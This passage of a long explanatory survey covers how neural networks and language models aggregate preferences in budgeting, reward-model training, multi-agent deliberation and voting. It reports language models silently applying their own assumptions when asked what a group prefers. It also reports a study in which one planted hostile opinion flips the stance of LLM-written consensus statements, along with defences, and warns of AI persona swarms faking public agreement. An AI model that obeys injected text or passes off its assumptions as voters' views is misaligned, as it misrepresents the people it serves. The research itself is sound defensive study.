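Maximising total approvals funds A, B and C and leaves the south with nothing. Maximising the number of residents who get something prevents this, but it scores the other two bundles equally, even though the last gives 40% of residents two thirds of the money. Proportional approval voting compromises by counting a resident's first funded project as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3, so it picks A, B and D.

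In *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024) trained networks on each of these three objectives. The network takes the approvals and project costs as input and gives every project a score. A program then funds the highest-scoring projects until the money runs out. The training elections were synthetic and had at most about 900 voters each. The tests included 130 real district votes in Warsaw, with an average of 2,982 voters.

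Where the best bundle was usually unique, as in Warsaw, the networks came closer to the exact rules than a standard shortcut that adds one project at a time. For proportional approval voting, the networks' combined error was 0.038, compared with 0.204 for the shortcut. Where many bundles tied, the shortcut had the lower error, 0.014 compared with 0.161 for the networks. These errors are based on average welfare and representation over whole sets of elections, so a low error doesn't mean that a particular district got the right projects.

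Fairstein and colleagues also consider a committee whose members disagree about the objective. They trained a network on a mixture of examples, 30% solved for total approvals and 70% for representation. Its average results were close to those of proportional approval voting, though the two could still choose different projects. Organisers could therefore set an objective by giving examples, without knowing any theory. The experiments did not test this with a real committee.

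This convenience makes the rules harder to debate, because residents can argue about a stated balance between popularity and representation, but hardly about 30,000 training examples. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) achieves favourable trade-offs with rules written by hand. One rule spends part of the budget, and a second spends the rest in a way that can offset imbalances left by the first. A town can openly debate how to divide the budget between the two rules. Fairstein and colleagues warn that their networks are hard to explain and have no worst-case guarantee, and recommend them only as support for the people making public budget decisions.

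### Who chooses the objective

Training on votes only partly relieves researchers of having to choose an objective. Koster and colleagues argue that it spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from making this choice, but they still chose the game, the voters and the use of vote totals. Their voting model also measures payouts against starting wealth, so moving one coin from a player with 10 to a player with 2 lowers the first player's measured payout by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.5. The pilot data support this measure, but it biases the network towards redistribution before training begins.

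*HCMD-zero* (2022) doesn't need researchers to choose a rival scheme. It starts with a random scheme and has people vote between two runs of it, according to *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review by Tacchetti, Koster and other members of the same group. Chance differences between the runs show which way to improve the scheme, and after about seven cycles it was more popular than strong schemes designed by people. But researchers still choose who votes. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that somebody must decide whom to sample and how to combine their preferences, and that simple majority rule can shut out legitimate minority views. Whoever runs such a system can make these decisions without asking the people who will live under the rule.

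### From a game to public policy

The players in the investment game were online workers in the UK and the US, who earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. The game assigned wealth at random, so nobody could claim to have earned it, and players couldn't hide their coins or move them elsewhere. They learned each scheme by playing under it, whereas most voters judge a tax policy from a description. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), a critical response, calls the approach "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning".

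Voting was also free. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) tests the effect of charging for votes, using groups of five who vote on how to redistribute a common fund. Each person receives 10 units per round, and a vote costs 0, 1 or 3 units, depending on the group. Charging for votes narrowed democratic cooperation, as the title indicates.

Simulations of whole economies cannot replace such experiments. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a system that learned tax rates from simulated workers. It recommended rates that few voters would accept: above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes.

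The experiments are good evidence that, in a game with fixed rules, a network can find a scheme that people prefer to each of several familiar ones after trying both. They don't measure how many citizens would vote for the same principle in a tax system, where a lead as small as 54.5% to 45.5% could easily disappear. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to approve or turn down.

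## How do language models combine conflicting preferences?

Unlike the players in the investment game, the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't know that they are voting. Training still has to combine their choices into one score for each answer, so it uses some rule to count them, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns a score $u(a)$ for every answer *a* from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula for this, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts scores into probabilities:

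$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

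The formula suits raters who share tastes and sometimes misjudge. But raters disagree, and the reward model is usually trained without information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does.

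The reason lies in a condition that the best-fitting scores must meet. For every answer *a*,

$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who chose *a* over *b*. If the left side were smaller, training could improve the fit by raising $u(a)$. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and so a higher total. Ranking answers by score is therefore the same as ranking them by how many comparisons they won, which is their Borda count.

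Suppose the 19 voters described earlier rated three answers, A, B and C. B would win 21 of its 38 comparisons, C would win 20 and A would win 16. The fitted scores are about 0.14 for B, 0.07 for C and −0.21 for A. The reward model therefore predicts that people prefer B to C 52% of the time, but 10 of the 19 voters prefer C. More ratings from the same people wouldn't correct this error.

How often raters compare each pair can also change the winner. If the company collected more than twice as many comparisons between B and C as between each of the other pairs, C would get the highest score. Whoever decides which answers raters see together can therefore influence the result, much as a chair can by setting the order of votes.

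### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. When the chatbot is trained on their ratings, it learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

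Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 80 users and raises it by 10 points for each of the other 20. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users choose the answer without the grant. If the 20 users gained only 2 points each, the average would fall by 0.4, and everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the answer they prefer, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

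The two rankings agree if people's opinions scatter around the average in much the same way for every answer. The researchers acknowledge that following average satisfaction has its own danger, because a small group with extreme feelings could outweigh everyone else.

A reward model can be designed to output a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating that people disagree about it. Researchers tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The method detected the mixture, since the answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on one kind of comparison at a time.

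The researchers then scored each answer by the first percentile of its range, which penalises divisive answers. They tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, and the better of the two new models did so 13% of the time. That new model was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

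Without the penalty, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit came from scoring answers by their worst case, which is itself an aggregation rule, close to giving every small group a veto. This rule works well for keeping out dangerous instructions, but on abortion or immigration it would tend to favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, including ones that avoid the question.

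### When everyone prefers the lower score

The Borda result assumes that training can give each answer any score. But a reward model has to score answers that no one has rated, so it computes scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They test whether training in this case satisfies two axioms. The Pareto principle here requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, training produces it.

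Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can violate both axioms, even when every person supplies a complete ranking. The Pareto failure is more surprising because every standard voting rule satisfies that axiom.

In a small example adapted from their proof, 100 people rate six answers that differ in detail and caution, both measured relative to answer Z. Sixty of them like detail, and like caution three times as much. The other 40 dislike detail and don't care about caution.

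| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| V | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| X | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 people prefer Y to Z, the 60 because it is more cautious and the 40 because it is less detailed. But fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all fifteen pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and caution about 0.09, which ranks Z above Y. Detail alone accounts for most of the differences between the six answers, and its weight is positive because most people like it. Training applies that same weight to Y and Z, where the majority cares more about caution. The result also violates majority consistency, because the 60 rank the answers alphabetically from U to Z and their own weights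 would produce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training satisfies the Pareto principle when scores are unrestricted. A large reward model can learn new features during training, which makes it more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often commercial systems fail this way.

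Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on Copeland. It puts first the answer with the highest Copeland score, choosing only among answers that some set of weights can place first without contradicting a unanimous preference. It then fills second place and each later place the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it ignores the size of majorities. It also requires the majority preference on every pair of answers, whereas a typical rater compares only a few pairs. The researchers suggest estimating the missing preferences from samples or from a model of each rater, which would bring back the prediction errors of virtual democracy.

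*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also handles incomplete rankings and majority cycles. On synthetic and real preference data, it violated the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. How to run the algorithm efficiently with many answers is still an open question.

Near-duplicates can distort a Borda ranking of answers, just as they can distort a ranking of draft group statements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites 2025 work that addresses this by weighting some comparisons more heavily in the Bradley–Terry loss.

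### How much satisfaction training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people are under a trained model, which a violated axiom doesn't show. Its measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction people would get from the best available model to the average they get from the trained one. A distortion of 5 means that average satisfaction could be as low as a fifth of what the best model would provide.

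In this analysis, each person chooses between answers according to an individual Bradley–Terry formula, where $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick the answer they like better. When $\beta$ is low, people waver over close calls, which reveals something about how strongly they feel. When it is high, they choose the same way whether the difference is large or small. The best distortion any method can guarantee is about $\beta/2$, so it gets worse as people become more consistent.

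One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that people would choose at least half the time over any alternative, without using individual scores. For the 19 voters, it would always give C. For three voters whose majorities form a cycle, it would give each option a third of the time.

RLHF does worse, and its distortion is exponentially worse when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as developers normally require. The distortion has no upper limit if developers do not draw the compared answers independently from one distribution.

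These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't estimate how much satisfaction users lose with today's chatbots. Nash learning also doesn't solve the Pell Grant problem, because with only two possible answers it always gives the majority its choice, as Borda does. And because it can randomize among answers, two people who ask the same question may get different ones, which would be hard to defend if the question were about eligibility for a benefit.

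### Making the choice openly

No method avoids every failure, so someone has to choose which failures to accept. Ge and colleagues cite a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, whose title states that social choice should guide how AI developers deal with diverse feedback.

Critics can argue that voting theory fits language models badly. An and Du cite an argument by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can give a vast range of answers and changes as the company collects more data. This is a good reason to be careful about which theorems carry over, but someone still has to decide whose ratings count and what should happen when they conflict.

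Ge and colleagues distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement about values. The standard statistical approach treats all disagreement as error around a shared truth, which is reasonable when raters judge whether a piece of code works. But when they judge an answer about euthanasia, two people can disagree without either being mistaken, and averaging their answers doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth. A company could therefore use one method for factual questions and another for disputes about values, and publish both along with a description of its raters, so that people outside the company could at least object to the choice.

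### Asking a chatbot to count the votes

A committee can also paste its members' rankings into a chatbot and ask what the group wants. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model every type of question 30 times.

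One type of task was counting how many people prefer one option to another, which is the basic operation behind most voting rules. The table gives the share of counts that were exactly correct when everyone had submitted a complete ranking.

| Model | 50 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |

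The models' errors on questions with definite answers disappeared once the researchers let them write and run code. Questions that the preferences don't settle were a more serious problem. Suppose a resident ranks ten projects and the town can fund either her first and tenth choices or her second and third. Her ranking doesn't determine which pair she prefers, because it doesn't show how much more she values her first choice than the others.

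All four models nearly always picked the set containing the single highest-ranked item, even when that set had only one item and the other had 20. They identified this rule as an assumption in at most 17% of these responses and applied it without comment in 70% to 100%. A council that received such an answer would take it for the residents' preference, even though part of it came from the model.

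Incomplete ballots led to a similar problem. If a voter lists option *a* but leaves out *b*, the ballot doesn't show whether she prefers *a* or knows nothing about *b*. With 50 options, 89% of Gemini's wrong counts and 83% of GPT-5.2's matched the total obtained by assuming she prefers *a*. This convention is sensible and a group might well adopt it, but the group should decide that before the vote, because the convention favours well-known options over obscure ones.

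One possible fix is to tell the model that it may answer "cannot be determined". Hosseini and colleagues added the words "if known" to their questions, and separately offered multiple-choice answers that included "there is not enough information to decide". Both changes helped on some tasks, and the multiple-choice version helped most. But in one test, models had to work out a preference from a chain of stated comparisons, and the extra option had mixed effects. Gemini got better at identifying unanswerable questions, but Claude chose the option even when an answer existed.

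The same trade-off appeared when the researchers asked the models for matchings that might not exist. Suppose an organiser wants a matching in which no student and mentor who are not paired with each other would be at least as happy together. If there are two students and two mentors, all indifferent about whom they work with, no such matching exists. Telling the models they could return an empty answer helped them recognise impossible cases, but they also declared more possible cases impossible.

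Letting the models run code didn't help with unanswerable questions about preferences. On the sets of projects and on rankings with missing items, the models were wrong every time because they wrote their assumption into the program. It would be safer for the group to decide how to treat gaps and ties, for ordinary software to count the votes, and for the language model at most to explain the result.

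The researchers generated the rankings at random and haven't tested whether more realistic preferences would change the results. They also didn't test newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which may well count more accurately. These models are less certain to stop filling gaps silently, because better arithmetic doesn't help a model detect missing information.

### When AI agents disagree

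Developers increasingly have several AI agents work on the same problem, so the agents' preferences also have to be combined. According to Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) in *KITA AI*, the agents in early systems debated and then settled any remaining disagreement by majority vote. Later researchers have tried to separate the effects of debate and voting.

Voting among agents can make sense when a question has a correct answer. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Different models may too, and the six that predicted Brazilian voters' choices seem to have done so.

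Questions of preference have no correct answer for a majority to find. If five agents running on the same model vote on whether a town should build a swimming pool, their votes show only what that model tends to write. The votes matter to the town only if each agent represents a resident.

Requiring unanimity gives every agent a veto, but how agents use it depends on the task. *RoundTable* (2024) compared decision rules for groups of agents. Under a unanimity rule, the frequency of offers to compromise rose from zero in the first round of a simulated exchange economy to 0.40 in the tenth. In a recommendation task under the same rule, agents almost never offered to compromise.

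Developers can also train agents to agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) pairs agents with opposing personas and uses a language model to judge whether they have reached agreement. The judge rejects vague principles without specific actions, as well as agreements that an agent accepts unwillingly. This rules out some of the empty consensus that a system like the Habermas Machine might produce. But the judge also treats agreeing to disagree as failure, so the agents have a reason to find a deal even when the people they represent would rather keep disagreeing.

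### Swiss lawmakers as agents

Gudiño-Rosero's team made a more ambitious attempt to tie agents to real people, building agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers in six parties from votes, speeches and party documents dated 2003 to 2023. The agents of each party then wrote joint statements on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote from 2024 onwards. The team wanted to see whether these statements would represent the range of opinion within a party better than the party's own press releases.

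A program first organised each lawmaker's record into a network of documents, policies, votes and affected groups, such as part-time workers. For every proposal, each lawmaker's agent searched this record and wrote a position consistent with the lawmaker's actual vote. A separate language model, the mediator, read all the positions and drafted four short statements. Each agent described what each draft got right, left out and distorted, then summed up its agreement in one sentence. Software converted that sentence into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences. The mediator then used the agents' comments to revise the draft with the highest average rating. The process ran for five rounds.

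An average rating favours large factions, so the researchers used a different measure to evaluate the statements. They grouped each party's lawmakers into *K* factions according to how they had voted in parliament, and calculated a statement's coverage as

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{\bar r_k \ge 3.75\}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is faction *k*'s average rating and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. If a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, and a statement satisfies only the two larger ones, its coverage is 0.5, even though those factions contain nine of the 13 lawmakers.

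The table shows how often the generated statements clearly had higher coverage than the party's press release. The first column of results uses ratings based on the lawmakers' past records, and the second uses ratings based on their speeches about the proposal. The last column gives the correlation between record-based and speech-based ratings of the press releases.

| Party | Records | Speeches | Correlation |
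|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The results look good for the Social Democrats and the Greens, whose agents were also the most consistent with the lawmakers' later speeches, but they are much less reliable for the other parties. The Liberals' success rate falls by more than half when the ratings come from speeches. The agents for the Swiss People's Party, the most conservative of the large parties, barely track what its lawmakers said. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative opinion may be more dispersed, or that left-wing politicians state more explicitly what they want done, and does not rule out bias in the models' training data.

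Only the agents simulating lawmakers rated the statements, and their feedback had also shaped the drafts. The press releases were not revised to address the agents' objections, and they had a different purpose, since parties publish them to persuade voters and often to appear united. The study therefore shows that a mediator can write text that satisfies simulated lawmakers, but real lawmakers might find that it represents their views less well.

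How the agents were organised also affected coverage. In one variation, each faction had its own mediator, and the party's mediator then combined the factions' statements. This increased coverage for the Greens and The Centre but reduced it for the other parties tested. Removing the mediator and letting the agents write the drafts themselves reduced coverage for all three parties in that test.

A statement with high coverage can still hide disagreement. On a proposed climate fund, The Centre's generated statement opposed the plan and added concerns about local government that the press release had left out, presenting all of this as the view of a single "we". Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that blending minority concerns into one voice can hide disputes voters need to know about, and proposes that future statements report where a party's lawmakers differ.

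### Reporting that there is no agreement

KITA AI, a system for exploring policy proposals, already reports disagreement as a result. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues designed it around needs United Nations staff had described. A language model or the user first chooses a set of stakeholders and gives each one a demographic background and values. Agents playing these stakeholders then make proposals and object to one another's arguments. Finally, the software reports the likely effects of each remaining position under several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the agents don't agree, the report gives the competing positions and the reasons for them.

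In the debate, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and if nobody answers the objection, the other side concedes the point. The program then uses the network of arguments to determine which proposals survive. In principle, one agent with an unanswered objection can defeat a proposal that all the others support. This protects minorities better than a majority vote does, but it also rewards the agent that argues most skilfully, and a language model may argue some positions better than others.

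Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe KITA AI as support for deliberation and "not a decision procedure", and warn against treating its output as a public consultation. They used it to replay past policy debates but report no measurements of its performance. Its stakeholders are invented, unlike the Swiss lawmakers, so the disagreements it reports depend on which stakeholders are included. The researchers note that later stages cannot recover a viewpoint that was missing at the start. If a language model picks the stakeholders for a housing policy and leaves out people living in temporary accommodation, the report may show a consensus that would not exist if they were included.

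## Can participants manipulate a learned aggregator?

The examples so far mostly assume that people report their real preferences. But a person may get a result they like better by reporting something else. This is an old problem with ballots, and it also affects group statements and the ratings used to train chatbots.

### Why a false ballot can pay

Under the Borda count, the 19 voters described at the start elect B with 21 points, ahead of C with 20 and A with 16. Six of them rank the options C, B, A, so their favourite loses by one point. Each of the six who falsely reports C, A, B takes a point from B and gives it to A:

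| False ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 21 | 20 | B |
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 20 | B and C tie |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 20 | C |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | 20 | C |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 20 | A and C tie |
| 5 | 21 | 16 | 20 | A |
| 6 | 22 | 15 | 20 | A |

Two or three false ballots elect C. Five or six elect A, which all six voters like least.

Suppose a voting rule always picks exactly one winner and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that either the rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite always wins, or there is some election in which a voter gets a better result by submitting a false ballot. Like Arrow's theorem, this result applies to trained networks too.

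There are only narrow ways around the theorem. If everyone judges the options along a single scale, a group can safely elect the median voter's favourite. A voter who wants a tax rate above the median gains nothing by naming an even higher one, and naming a low one can only move the result further from what they want. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by casting a false ballot. But Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* explains that such a rule must pick at random among rules that each either count only one person's ballot or let only two options win.

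Conitzer and Walsh also explain why false ballots are a problem. People who know how others will vote can cast more effective ballots than people who don't. A widely liked option can lose because voters expect it to lose and vote for something else, and afterwards nobody knows how popular it was.

Some researchers have hoped that useful false ballots would be too hard to compute. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, no known method finds such a ballot quickly in every case as the number of options grows. Conitzer and Walsh warn that this difficulty may give a false sense of security, because the hard cases may be rare. In one set of tests they cite, an algorithm often found such ballots quickly even with hundreds of options. Computation is even less of an obstacle in a committee choosing among five options, where a member who knows the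 other ballots can try all 120 possible rankings, whether an ordinary formula or a neural network counts the ballots.

### Networks that learn to vote strategically

Voters rarely know all the other ballots. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a network can vote strategically when given only what a poll might reveal. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting methods, in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

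Each network acts for one voter. It receives a number for how much that voter likes each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many voters rank each candidate first, who wins each pairwise contest, or who would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then picks a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured how much better the result was for the voter, on average, than with an honest ballot, and compared this gain with that of an ideal strategist who knows every other ballot.

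Borda was among the easiest methods to exploit, and even small networks could do it. Plurality was also vulnerable, and so was Black's method, which uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. Instant runoff resisted networks with limited information quite well, although an ideal strategist could gain a lot by manipulating it.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. In one of the three simulated electorates, where voters prefer candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either method. In the other two, large networks could gain somewhat by manipulating any of the eight methods, even when they knew only who wins each pairwise contest.

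These results are a problem for learned aggregators because many of those aggregators resemble Borda. Pairwise rules resist false ballots better than Borda does, but they are more affected by proxies' prediction errors. A group using proxies may still reasonably choose Borda, since deceiving a proxy requires answering its training questions falsely, often without knowing which decisions it will later vote on. A committee that collects new ballots for every decision has less reason to choose Borda.

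The experiments also suggest caution about publishing a trial count before a vote, which is one way to use a network as an adviser. Networks given only the expected winner achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal strategist's gain against instant runoff. Against Minimax and Split Cycle, they gained almost nothing or did worse than an honest voter would.

Strategic voting advice is becoming inexpensive to produce. Holliday and colleagues trained all their networks on nine Apple computers and up to 16 rented cloud machines, and they note that people might use such networks to help them vote. This could reduce the advantage of well-informed voters, because everybody could have the same adviser. But if all six voters who rank C, B, A follow the same advice to move B to the bottom, they elect A, their last choice. The experiments had only one strategic voter per election, so they don't show what happens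 when every voter gets strategic advice. They also don't apply to large elections, where a single ballot almost never changes the winner.

### Hostile text in a group statement

Participants who write opinions instead of ranking options on a ballot can include text meant to redirect the model that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero, Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo tested how well language models that write group statements resist it.

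The team took 62 policy questions, each with three to six opinions from the Habermas Machine's experiments in the UK, and had seven language models write a consensus statement for each set of opinions. They replaced one opinion with a hostile text that pushed for or against the policy, and had the models write the statement again. A program classified every statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the hostile text changed this classification. The team counted only cases where the original statement matched the majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

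The hostile text often changed the position of the models' statements. When it supported the policy, 58% of the statements that had opposed the policy changed to support. When it criticised the policy, 35.3% of the supporting statements changed to opposition. All seven models were more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous, which typically happened when the group was evenly split. Of the ambiguous statements, 79.2% changed to support when the text was supportive, and 49.2% changed to opposition when it was critical.

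Some of this extra weakness may come from the aggregator correctly counting a changed opinion. If two people support a policy and two oppose it, replacing one opponent with an honest supporter creates a majority of three to one, and a faithful statement should change. The team compared the hostile texts with the original opinions, but not with honest opinions on the same side as the attacker, so the figures don't separate obeying an attacker from counting a changed opinion. This explanation doesn't work for clear majorities, because if four out of five people oppose a policy, one changed opinion should never produce a statement in favour.

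In nearly all the models, hostile texts also succeeded more often when they pushed towards the manifesto positions of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that mostly favour independence from the UK. This weakness could therefore help some parties more than others.

The team then added defences to one small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B:

| Defences in use | Failure rate |
|---|---|
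| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious opinions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus summaries that replace the original opinions | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the hostile texts without flagging any real opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten points. Hostile text therefore can't have caused most of the failures that remained. The model was probably bad at working out what most of the remaining people thought, which Gudiño-Rosero identifies as a general weakness of untrained models. This would also explain why training the model to count helped most. Giving a model a calculator instead of training it to count left the failure rate at 29.6%.

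The defences have drawbacks. Even without an attack, the defended model changed the position of about 15% of the statements. Summaries can also lose some of what a person meant. The near-perfect detection rate is unlikely to last, since Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and design texts to get past it. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tried a different training method, which gave only limited protection when the consensus was ambiguous.

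All seven models were small or inexpensive, so the rates may differ for the largest current systems. The tests also covered only drafting one statement from a set of opinions. In a full session with the Habermas Machine, people rank and critique statements, so they have a chance to catch one that misrepresents the group. Gudiño-Rosero suggests having participants choose among summaries of the opinions before the model writes a consensus. Another suggestion is to combine statements in stages, so that a hostile text at first reaches only one small group.

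### False ratings in training

Raters can influence a chatbot much as voters influence an election. If the 19 voters were rating three answers, two of the six who prefer C could give C the highest score by falsely choosing A over B.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem persists in methods that learn separate preferences for each rater. In an example adapted from the paper, one rater cares only about detail and another only about caution. Answer X scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. Training that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses X, by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, her apparent satisfaction with X falls to 0, and Y wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while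 the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Removing every incentive to lie can also make the result much worse for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* raters, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. Such a method may have to follow one rater and ignore the rest. Suppose ten raters would all be almost completely satisfied with one answer, but the one the method follows slightly prefers another that is worthless to the other nine. The method picks the second answer, and average satisfaction falls from nearly 1 to 0.1.

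They compromise by estimating the weight each rater gives to each quality, then using the median weight instead of the average. If five raters give caution weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the average are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the median stays at 3 but the average jumps to 22. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the plausible medians.

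This leaves a small incentive to lie, because the estimates contain errors. The most a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when each person rates four times as many pairs. With enough raters and enough ratings from each, the trained model also approaches the one that maximises average satisfaction. Both results assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the model can adjust each quality independently. In real answers it often can't. For example, adding warnings to a short answer makes it longer.

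Using the median can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant helps 20 users so much that average satisfaction rises, but it makes the other 80 slightly less satisfied. The median effect is a loss, so a median rule leaves the grant out. Those 20 users can't change this result, whether they exaggerate or answer honestly.

The theorems show that raters can have a reason to lie, but not that many do. A paid rater who supplies a tiny share of a company's data has little to gain from lying. Manipulation is a greater risk when a few people supply most of the ratings, or when an organised group rates answers on a subject it cares about.

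### Fake participants

Ordinary ballots limit the damage one dishonest person can do. In the 19-voter election, each of the six can take at most one point from B, and everyone can work out that limit before the vote. A hostile text has no such limit, since one text among a handful of opinions often reversed the whole group's position. An official who summarised the same opinions by hand might be biased or careless, but would be very unlikely to follow instructions written in one of them.

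An attacker can get around the limits on a single ballot by submitting many ballots. Rules that treat all participants alike give a fake participant the same influence as a real one. Elections prevent this with a register of voters, but an open online consultation may have nothing similar. Organisers could once spot some campaigns because the submissions were nearly identical. Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* reports a warning in *Science* that groups of AI personas could instead adapt to a discussion and create the appearance of public agreement. The warning is a forecast and does not measure how often this has happened.

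Methods that protect minorities can be especially useful to an attacker with fake accounts. Suppose 100 residents take part in a process that produces five statements, each representing a fifth of the participants. If an attacker adds 25 fake accounts, the total rises to 125 and each statement represents 25 accounts. By all giving one statement the highest rating and every other statement the lowest, the fake accounts can secure it one of the five places, and a council would then read it as the view of a fifth of the town.

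Detectors for hostile text don't catch fake participants who submit ordinary opinions. Organisers have to check that each account belongs to a real, eligible person, or choose whom to invite, as the Sortition Foundation did for the Habermas Machine's online assembly.

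## Which real decisions have used learned aggregators?

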